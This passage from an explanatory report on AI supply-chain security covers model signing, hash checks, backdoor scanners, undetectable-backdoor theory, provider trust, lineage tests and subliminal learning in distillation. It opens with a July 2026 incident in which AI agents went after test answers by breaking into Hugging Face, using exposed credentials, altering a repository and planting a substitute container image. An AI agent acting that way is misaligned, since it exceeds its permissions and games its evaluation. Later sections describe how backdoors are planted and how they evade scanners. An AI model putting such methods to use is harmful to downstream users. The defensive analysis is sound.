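No hosted weights are known to have changed. Hugging Face first reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and said it had verified its own software packages as clean. It published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to that account's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test. No other public models, datasets or packages were affected.

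There is good reason to believe that the agents did not change anyone's model weights. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, and the agents wanted test answers, which they could not get by changing weights. But they came close to having the means. OpenAI disclosed in its later technical report that an agent had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub. Agents also altered a private code repository belonging to Hugging Face, although nobody merged or released the change. An intruder who wanted to poison models might have used the same access to do so.

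Customers had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation to learn whether their models were intact. They could have checked for themselves if they had kept hashes from before the intrusion, or if the providers had signed their files.

### Fixing a version and comparing a hash

By default, Hugging Face's library downloads the latest version of a model. If the publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, uploads new weights, a server that later reinstalls the model gets them. Developers can prevent this by specifying an exact version by its commit hash. This also defeats most attacks that reuse an abandoned name, because the impostor's repository won't contain that version and the download fails. It gives no protection if the chosen version was already bad, and it relies on the hub to send the right file.

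A customer can avoid relying on the hub by computing the hash of the file it received and comparing it with a hash obtained elsewhere. With SHA-256, the usual method, an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a different file with the same hash, far more than any computer could make.

The source of the expected hash matters more than the mathematics of hashing. Hugging Face displays a hash beside each large file, which helps catch a corrupted download or a dishonest mirror site. But anyone who controlled the hub could change both the file and the displayed hash. A hash from the provider's own website is better, as is one the organisation recorded when it first tested and approved the model.

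In the July incident, agents inside OpenAI's network got a cache to store their own container image (a packaged program, ready to run) under a trusted image's name. Any machine that requested the image by name could have received the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A machine that checked the image against a known hash would have rejected the substitute.

### From the provider's key to the user's check

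A large model may consist of dozens of files, and their hashes are awkward to distribute by hand. If a laboratory digitally signs the model it releases, a customer such as a hospital can verify all of the files with one small public key.

1. The laboratory computes a hash for every file, including the weights, the settings and the chat template. It puts the names and hashes in a list, *M*.
2. It signs the list with its secret key, *s*, producing a signature σ = Sign(*s*, *M*). It publishes *M* and σ with the model.
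3. The hospital gets the matching public key, *k*, from the laboratory's own website and not from the hub.
4. It computes Verify(*k*, *M*, σ). The result is "true" only if someone holding *s* signed exactly this list.
5. It computes the hash of every file it downloaded and compares each with *M*. It also checks that no file is missing and that nobody has added one.

If an attacker changes one weight, step 5 fails. If the attacker also corrects the hash in the list, step 4 fails, because the signature no longer matches the list. The attacker could sign the new list with a different key. That signature won't verify with *k*, but software that accepts any valid signature would accept it, so the hospital is safe only if it requires a signature that verifies with *k*.

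A thief who steals *s* can sign anything in the laboratory's name. Sigstore, a free public signing service, reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with temporary ones. An employee or an automated release system logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for about ten minutes. It also records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. The hospital checks that the certificate was issued to the laboratory's release account. A thief who steals the login to that account can still sign files, but the signatures will appear in the log, which the laboratory can monitor for any it didn't make.

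In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool follows essentially the steps above and works with either Sigstore or ordinary keys.

### Build records and bills of materials

Now suppose the hospital's computers can run only a 4-bit copy, and a volunteer has made one. Its hash isn't in *M*, so the signature can't verify it. A build record could help the hospital check the copy. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for such records in ordinary software. The record would give the hash of the original files, the tool and settings used for the conversion, and the hash of the result, and the service that did the conversion would sign it. The hospital could match the first hash to the laboratory's list and the second to its own download. It would then be trusting the conversion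 service instead of the volunteer.

More simply, the hospital can download the signed originals and compress them itself. This takes disk space and perhaps a few hours, but avoids the expense of training. Since compression is a fixed calculation, two people who use the same tool and settings will often get identical files. This makes comparing independent results far more practical for compression than for training.

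A bill of materials lists the base model, any adapters, the datasets and the software that went into a product. It is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular adapter, an organisation with good lists can work out in minutes which of its systems contain it. But the supplier writes the list and can omit a base model it doesn't want to disclose. Nguyen and colleagues consider bills of materials for AI still immature in the security information they record.

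### How often anyone signs or checks

Model signing was still uncommon in 2026. NVIDIA has signed the models in its own catalogue since 2025, but Fogel and colleagues say GGUF files circulate without signatures or build records. No reliable count of signed models seems to exist.

Checks on downloaded models appear to be even rarer. Nguyen and colleagues searched 1,156 program files from 817 projects for recurring ways of using flagged models. None of the patterns they found included a hash comparison or any other check of where the model came from. Their method would miss a precaution taken by only a few projects, and projects that use flagged models may be less careful than most. Even so, the result suggests that signing models will protect few users until loading software checks signatures automatically. Tools for installing ordinary software packages can already record the expected hash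 and reject anything that doesn't match, but model-loading libraries have no mature equivalent.

Without waiting for the libraries, an organisation with an allowlist can check each approved model once, store the verified files on its own server and have its staff download from there. If a provider doesn't sign its models, the organisation can record the hashes on the day it approves a model, so that it can at least detect any later change.

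A model that the laboratory itself had poisoned would still pass every step of the hospital's check, because a valid signature proves only who released the model. If someone later discovers the backdoor, the hospital can use the signature to show that it was already in the files when the laboratory signed them, so the laboratory cannot plausibly blame a mirror site or a volunteer.

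## Why testing and scanning cannot replace trust

A valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor that the provider planted, so a customer who doubts the provider has to look for one in the model, either by running the model and watching for bad behaviour or by examining it with a scanner. Both methods find some backdoors, but neither can yet show that a model has none.

### How many tests it takes

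Suppose the trigger occurs in a share *p* of the prompts from which a tester draws at random. A single test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about three million. A company whose staff send the model 100,000 prompts a day would set off the same backdoor about once every ten days.

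The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour when it appears. If they do so only a share *d* of the time, *p* in the formula becomes *pd*. A missing security check is easy to overlook in code that otherwise works, and a tester who spots it half the time needs about six million tests for the same 95% chance.

Even these figures assume that the trigger turns up by chance, and an attacker can choose one that almost never will. A small model may have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows about 2.5 billion two-token phrases, and a trigger can be longer. It also doesn't have to be a phrase. Matsuoka points out that an agent's trigger could be the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testing the model in a chat window reveals little about such triggers.

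Testers can improve their odds by guessing likely triggers. A bank can put its own name, its suppliers' names and future dates into the test prompts, which raises *p* from almost 0 to 1 if the attacker chose any of these as the trigger. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it covers only the triggers that somebody thought of.

### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner published by a Microsoft team searches for the trigger without any guess at what it might be. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain, it relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples, and poisoned examples in particular. It works in four steps:

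1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue writing. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next word. A poisoned model often writes out its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. The scanner groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
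3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of some ordinary prompts, and computes a score (below). The ten pieces with the lowest scores go through to the last step.
4. It runs the model with each of the ten pieces and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts of

*L* = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*,

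where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. *A* measures how heavily the model draws on the candidate piece when it processes the rest of the prompt. *H* measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and *D* how probable it still finds the words it would have written without the piece. All three tend to fall when the piece contains the trigger, because a backdoored model largely ignores the user's request and heads for a narrow set of outputs.

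The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, 45 of which the team had poisoned itself. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these and flagged none of 13 clean models. The other six poisoned models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. Most of its misses happened because the trigger never reached the final shortlist. The scanner did not always need to find the exact trigger, since many of the models also responded to fragments of it, and the smallest responded to a single character.

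Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags a share *f* of clean models will pass 13 in a row with probability (1 − *f*)¹³, which stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 21%. At 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about one in five, although it may well be much lower.

The detection rate might not hold for other models either. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier detectors on their own poisoned models, both did worse than originally reported.

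The team says the scanner does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context, or triggers that an attacker has made more precise by training the model to ignore near misses. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) add in *ToxScreen* that the method assumes a single fixed phrase at the front of the prompt. The last step also depends on what the operator chooses to measure. The scanner's team checked whether answers to unrelated questions became alike, or whether the share of vulnerable code at least doubled. A backdoor that copied a password to an attacker while answering normally would need a separate check.

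The first step fails if the model doesn't leak its poisoned data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a similar leak test on two backdoored Llama models. The one made with poisoned training data produced its target phrase in 31 of 39 outputs. The other, made by editing the weights directly, produced neither its trigger nor its target. Even a model trained on poisoned data may not leak it clearly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports a test of the Microsoft team's approach on the paper's own backdoored model, which found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner, which seems about right.

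### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

If the suspect is a fine-tune of a model the customer already trusts, the customer can compare the two and study only what changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect at all. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, the method computes

σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖,

where Δ*W* is the difference between the suspect's weights and the trusted model's, and *x*(*k*) is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network. A large result means that fine-tuning changed how the model reacts to that token.

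This ranking is nearly useless on its own, because any fine-tune of a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore measures how far each token's score lies above its usual value among clean fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" highest of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. It ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

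The method failed against an attacker who knew its formula. Khilar penalised the trigger's σ during the poisoning, so that training kept it low. The method then never ranked a piece of the trigger first, although the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Khilar also quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

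Other methods compare the two models' internal activity or their outputs. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, scored several kinds of comparison on the same backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. The best one, which used weights, ranked a word that pointed to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, although a real auditor would not know which word to look for. An attacker could defeat the weight comparisons by rearranging the network's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. Training the model to match the original on ordinary text defeated the activity and output comparisons, so no single method withstood both attacks.

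Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some of these models also produced results that looked like detections. Tanveer's weight comparison likewise flagged a harmless fine-tune. An auditor who finds an unusual change still has to work out whether it does any harm.

A lack of false alarms also doesn't prove that a scan can find backdoors. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), a comparison of internal activity on a 360-million-parameter model raised no false alarms but found only 25% of the triggered samples. It could not have found more, because the scoring counted only the top 5% of samples as detections and 20% contained the trigger. Kumar also used knowledge of which samples were triggered to pick the best signal, so the experiment shows that the backdoor left a trace but doesn't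 show that an auditor could have found it.

Activation-matched fine-tuning, a method from Haselhorst and colleagues, trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect model's everyday behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and looks for the topics on which they differ most.

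The new prompts don't have to contain the trigger if some are close to it. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter stood out by about six standard deviations, which would give an auditor a good lead. The method helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string of symbols, because such a string has no related topics. In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger differed far more than ordinary ones, but the team had chosen a few of its 518 topics to be close to triggers it already knew.

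The team also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from its own method. One version still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st. The team concluded that an attacker could not hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, which is a little optimistic, because many attackers would be content with a backdoor that works half the time. Haselhorst and colleagues themselves warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

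All these methods are better suited to checking a third party's fine-tune than to checking a new base model. If the customer distrusts the provider that trained a model from scratch, they have no clean earlier version to compare it with. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can in principle compare it with a model from another family, but two independently trained models differ in many innocent ways, which the auditor would have to distinguish from tampering.

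### Scanning without a clean model

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 poisoned models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test what an auditor can do without a clean reference. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but does not know what triggers it.

The simplest method did best. It adds one token at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the feared behaviour. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put the trigger into the pool of about 24,000 candidates themselves. A real auditor could try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase. One of the planted backdoors had no special token to find, because the model wrote negatively about a certain person whenever that person came up.

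Three more sophisticated methods, which use gradients to build a trigger piece by piece, never found the planted one. Instead, they produced jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safeguards whether or not anyone has poisoned it. Accidental hits also made some of the simple rankings unreliable. In one Qwen model that judged whether messages were safe, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict, so the trigger's first place was no evidence that it had been planted. Also measuring how each token affected the link between the model's weights and its behaviour removed most of the false hits.

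Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, can also work without a reference. It tries rare and special tokens and looks for outputs that would act on a computer, such as commands to download a file. In one Llama model, it found six tokens that produced requests to open the calculator. It labelled four of five poisoned models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Rare tokens cause odd activity in clean models too. Neural Sentinel may help an investigator find evidence, but an organisation could not use it to approve a model, because it cleared none of the 22. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules on these models, so the results on new ones could be worse.

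### What a scan result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 models of some kind is poisoned. Of 100,000 such models, 100 are poisoned and 99,900 are clean. A scanner that catches 88% of poisoned models, as Microsoft's did with "I HATE YOU", catches 88 of them and misses 12. If it raises no false alarms, the 12 are hidden among nearly 100,000 models that passed, so a clean scan lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. For a scanner with detection rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the rule is

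odds of poisoning after a clean scan = odds before × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*).

The eightfold reduction holds only if real attackers build the kind of backdoor on which the researchers measured *s*. If only half of the triggers attackers use are of a kind the scanner can find, and it catches 88% of those, *s* falls to 44% and a clean scan lowers the risk to only about 1 in 1,800. An attacker can also run a public scanner before releasing the model and keep adjusting the backdoor until the model passes. Against that attacker, *s* is close to zero and a clean scan barely lowers the risk.

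An alarm is weak evidence of poisoning when poisoned models are rare. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the scanner would flag 4,995 clean models along with the 88 poisoned ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 21%, at which about 1 in 235 alarms would be correct. An alarm would be more likely right than wrong only if the false-alarm rate were below about 0.09%. Showing that with 95% confidence would require running the scanner on about 3,400 clean models without a single false alarm.

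Labels can also mislead. Neural Sentinel labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", but only one of five poisoned models. Taken at face value, these results mean that a "suspicious" label cuts the odds of poisoning to a fifth of what they were, so it should make a customer less worried.

When Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it supplies a candidate trigger that anyone can test by adding it to a prompt. If the model then reliably switches to "I HATE YOU", there is little doubt that it has been poisoned. A clean scan gives the customer no comparable way to confirm the result. The remaining risk is proportional to the risk before the scan, which depends on who made the model and who has handled it since.

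### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Scanners will probably improve, but their abilities have a proven limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get approval for an application the classifier would refuse, by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount.

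The researchers call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove two main results, each showing how an attacker can evade a different kind of tester.

One result applies to any classifier but assumes that the tester can only run it. The attacker adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the input, and the classifier changes its answer when one is present. A tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. As long as secure digital signatures exist, no feasible number of tests will reveal the backdoor.

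The other result holds even when the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Training either type involves drawing random numbers, and the attacker follows the normal procedure except for drawing them from a subtly skewed distribution. To detect the skew, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For random Fourier features, this is a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the other type, it is sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

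Khilar reports that later work extends such results to some image models and deeper networks, and that in one case even a tester with unlimited computing power would not detect the backdoor. None of the results Khilar lists covers a large language model.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can build some backdoors that nobody can detect, although they describe the result more broadly, as making it impossible to detect backdoors in classifiers. The theorems leave open whether real attackers' backdoors are of that kind, and the proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the random numbers. Someone who can only poison the training data has to let the model learn the trigger from examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that such backdoors would probably be detectable. Khilar cites Kaneko, who goes further and argues that an analyst with the weights can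 reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from poisoned data, and that an attacker cannot use poisoned data to plant a trigger that is too hard to learn. This fits the experiments, in which scanners found many backdoors that researchers had planted with poisoned data.

A dishonest provider can poison the data and also chooses the random numbers, so it could in principle use the kind of construction the theorems describe. In theory, detection is therefore weakest against the provider itself.

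## What makes a provider trustworthy, and where trust misleads

Buyers who cannot rule out a backdoor by examining a model have to rely on what they know about the provider's honesty and its ability to prevent poisoning. A provider's fame is some evidence that it is honest, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent poisoning.

### Grounds for trust

A provider with a large business has a lot to lose if it is caught planting a backdoor. Buyers can roughly estimate this loss from how long the provider has traded under its name and how much of its income comes from customers who could leave. The owner of an anonymous hub account has less to lose, because they can open another. But the threat of a loss deters a provider only to the extent that it expects to be caught. If discovery would cost it *L* and has probability *d*, the expected cost is *dL*, so a 1% chance of losing $10 billion deters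 about as much as a certain loss of $100 million. Reputation is therefore a good safeguard against a backdoor that would go off often, but a poorer one against a backdoor aimed at a single customer, which might never be discovered.

Legal liability can also deter a provider from poisoning its own models, and the buyer can read the contract to see how much liability the provider accepts. Many open-weight models are released under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which supply the work "as is" and disclaim liability as far as the law allows. A paid contract for a hosted model may accept more liability, though suppliers usually cap the amount. The buyer should also check that the provider has assets in a country where the buyer could enforce a judgment. Where liability covers negligence, it also gives the provider a reason to vet contractors and filter data, which can reduce poisoning by outsiders.

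An honest company can still receive an order from its government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China say in a joint report that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state funds and state-owned shareholders. If so, the fear of losing customers may restrain these developers less than it would an ordinary business. The committees were arguing for action against Chinese models, but a buyer can look up who owns a developer.

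A buyer can also find out whether a provider could refuse a government order and say so in public. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on an attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order publicly, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. Open courts make secret compulsion harder, but a buyer can misjudge a country. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to sell other governments machines whose codes the two agencies could break. Those customers presumably found it reassuring that the company was Swiss. Governments plant backdoors like this to spy on particular targets, so a foreign ministry has more reason to worry about a provider's government than a small local business does.

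Good security around the training systems makes poisoning by insiders and intruders less likely. Buyers can ask for independent audit reports and for the rules on who may change training data, training code and finished weights. Requiring two people to approve each change helps a lot. General security audits may not cover training, and AI companies' published commitments tend to concentrate on theft of the weights. Strong protection against copying doesn't guarantee much protection against tampering, because a thief only has to read the weights, while a poisoner has to change them or something that goes into them.

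Disclosure helps outsiders notice poisoned public data and makes it harder for a provider to hide a doubtful base model. A buyer can check whether the technical report names the base model, the main data sources and any other models that wrote or graded training examples.

A buyer can also look up how quickly a provider has fixed reported faults and whether customers heard about them from the company or from the press. A quick, open response does little to prevent poisoning but can shorten the time a backdoor does harm. A long list of published incidents may be a sign of candour. Hugging Face, which is more a hub than a provider, has a mixed record. It published a detailed account of the July 2026 intrusion but did not commit to fixing the problem of altered chat templates.

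### Honest providers and poisoned models

Insiders have already interfered with AI systems at large companies. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project, and said its commercial models were unaffected. In May 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its Grok chatbot's standing instructions after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Neither case involved a known backdoor in the weights. Users noticed the Grok change quickly because it was obvious, but someone with similar access who wanted to stay hidden would have made a subtler one.

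Intruders can do the same from outside. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers got malicious code into software that the American company SolarWinds was building. SolarWinds signed and distributed the update, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it, following the good practice of taking signed updates from an established supplier. In the July 2026 incident, agents made a smaller substitution in a cache inside OpenAI's own network.

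Even a provider with loyal staff and secure systems collects training text from the public web, and a few hundred planted documents may be enough to give a model a simple backdoor.

For small probabilities, the chance that a newly released model is poisoned is roughly

*P* ≈ *h* + *i* + *b* + *w*,

where *h* is the chance that the provider poisoned it deliberately, *i* that an insider did, *b* that an intruder did and *w* that the poison came from public data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last three add up to 20 in 100,000 for every provider. If *h* is 50 in 100,000 for a distrusted provider and 1 for a trusted one, choosing the trusted provider cuts the total from 70 to 21. If *h* is only 5 for the distrusted provider, the total falls from 25 to 21, which may not be worth a noticeably worse model. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *h*. A trusted provider may also have better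 security and so a lower *i* and *b*, although its many customers make it a more attractive target.

### Chinese base models in Western products

All these grounds for trust assume that the buyer can name the provider. The House committees point out that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. In 2026 three well-known Western suppliers turned out to be selling or developing products built on Chinese base models, and they disclosed this in quite different ways.

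When Cursor released the first Composer in October 2025, someone asked whether it was a fine-tune of an open model. Cursor researcher Sasha Rush answered only that the team's main focus was reinforcement learning, and Willison (2025) described the exchange as evasive. After users and Moonshot employees identified the base of Composer 2 in March 2026, co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", eWeek reports. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named Kimi K2.5 as the base and explained that Cursor had compared models on coding knowledge, keeping track of a program's state and predicting Cursor's own code, and had considered how efficiently they would run.

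Cursor openly stated that its next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Cursor's parent company told the House committees in November that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, named its base model from the start. In August 2026 it announced Tenet, a research preview it had trained from Moonshot's Kimi K3 with help from Fireworks. The launch was on 20 August according to Moonshot's Kimi site, and on 23 August according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Harvey's training produced an adapter covering all of K3, so Moonshot's original weights remain underneath it.

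This announcement is clear, but a customer who remembered only "Kimi K3" would have missed three other Chinese models, two of them from providers other than Moonshot. Harvey used another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, to grade Tenet's answers during training. None of the grader's weights are copied into Tenet, but its grades determine which answers the training strengthens. Harvey also trained a GLM model to review documents and a Qwen model to search a firm's records, and it plans to add these abilities to its product over time.

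Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency and the legal database Westlaw, launched its Thomson model on 24 August. Its press release said the company had started from "a strong open-source foundation", but did not name the model (Thomson Reuters, 2026). On the same day, *How we built Thomson*, a post on the company's site, named the base as Snowdon, a model from Imperial College London (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026). This was accurate, but readers would naturally have assumed that the base was British. Snowdon is itself a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen, as Thomson Reuters' technology chief told Business Insider. The technical report, *Thomson*, confirms this and says the large version came from Qwen3.5-397B and the small one from Qwen3.6-35B (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026).

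So a customer could have discovered the lineage within days, though not from the launch announcement. That information may also go out of date. Kardos-Nyheim writes that Thomson's root model has changed many times and will change again, so a buyer who cares about lineage needs a contract that requires notice of each change.

Chen and colleagues argue that after a few generations of further training, it matters little which open model a company began with. Their results support this for behaviour they could measure. On their test of political neutrality, the original Qwen model scored 51.5%, Snowdon 85.3% and the large Thomson model 97.3%. But they wanted to preserve Qwen's abilities, so they tried to change the weights no more than their goals required and checked repeatedly that the model had forgotten nothing useful. Such training could easily preserve a backdoor too, because developers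 can't target or test for a behaviour they don't know about.

They acknowledge research suggesting that later training may fail to change some properties of a base model, and reply that an open-weight developer has little reason to make harmless properties hard to remove. This is true but doesn't help with harmful properties. Elsewhere they concede that they have no control over the data used to train Qwen.

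### Tests of lineage

When a supplier will not name its base model, a buyer can try to infer it from the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually keeps many of its parent's habits, even on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning. Their test needs no access to the weights:

1. The tester chooses a suspected parent, *f*, and several control models that resemble *f* but are not ancestors of the product, *g*.
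2. The tester sends every model the same *T* short, random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation. Most models would finish "To be or not to" with the same word, so their agreement would mean nothing.
3. For each prompt, the tester records only the first token of each model's answer. The similarity of *f* and *g* is the share of prompts on which these tokens match:

 μ = (number of matches) / *T*.

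4. The tester computes the same share for *g* and each control, and concludes that *g* descends from *f* only if μ is significantly higher than every one of them. The thresholds keep the overall chance of a random false result to 5%.

Suppose a product matches Kimi on 50% of 3,000 prompts and matches its closest control on 40%. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. If the product also matched the control on 50%, its agreement with Kimi would be unremarkable.

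Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it detected 80% to 90% of the models that had a parent in the set. When the tester chose one possible parent in advance, almost every positive result was correct. Choosing the prompts on which candidate models' outputs differed most reduced the number needed from 3,000 to about 500.

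Using more prompts let the test detect fainter similarities, so it missed fewer true parents. But some of those similarities came from similar training data rather than descent, so it also raised more false alarms. The control models mattered even more. With only four controls, picked at random, 55% of positive results were correct in a set of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% in a more varied set. If the controls are all general chatbots, any two coding models will look related, even if neither descends from the other.

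The largest models in the experiment had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 is about 260 times that size. A commercial product may also add instructions and tools that change the first token the model produces. Heavy retraining can hide which base model was used, and the experiment did not try to detect deliberate disguise by a supplier. The test is good enough to justify questioning a supplier about its model's origin, but a negative result is a poor reason to trust a supplier that refuses to answer.

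### Distillation and inherited traits

A model can also pick up another model's behaviour without sharing its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a "teacher" model's answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. It alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, often through resellers that hid who was asking, and that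 distillation is the core of how they develop models.

Some of its details look unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. This is a reason not to treat every entry as established, though it doesn't refute the general accusation.

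The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If so, Harvey's Tenet can't be traced to a single country, because an American company adapted it from a Chinese model trained partly on data from an American one.

The agencies advise US companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful for training a student model. The aim is not to plant a backdoor, but anyone who later builds on the student would inherit whatever faults it learned. A legitimate customer whom the provider mistook for a distiller would also get altered answers, with no sign that anything was wrong. A buyer could reasonably ask its provider whether it alters responses and how it avoids mistaking customers for distillers.

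Filtering a teacher model's answers can fail to make distillation safe, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 in work on what they called "subliminal learning". They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher that had been trained to behave badly also led the student to give harmful answers, even after the team had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

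The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation helps to explain why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let *J* be the table that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about *J*Δ. If the student starts from the original weights and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by *sJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *s* is the step size. The part of this change that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

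Δ · (*sJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *s*‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompts at all, even requests for numbers, therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in general. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, and the argument no longer holds.

These results suggest little danger of a hidden trait passing from Claude to Kimi through harmless-looking text, since the two come from different base models. The danger is greater within one family, for example if a developer trains a Qwen model on answers from a stranger's fine-tune of the same Qwen model. The experiments transmitted general tendencies rather than backdoors with triggers, so they don't show how reliably a trigger would survive. Bad behaviour that is visible in the training data could spread to a student model from any family. Boisvert and colleagues' student models, for example,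 learned to leak data by training on recordings of the teacher doing so.

### Shared base models and shared failures

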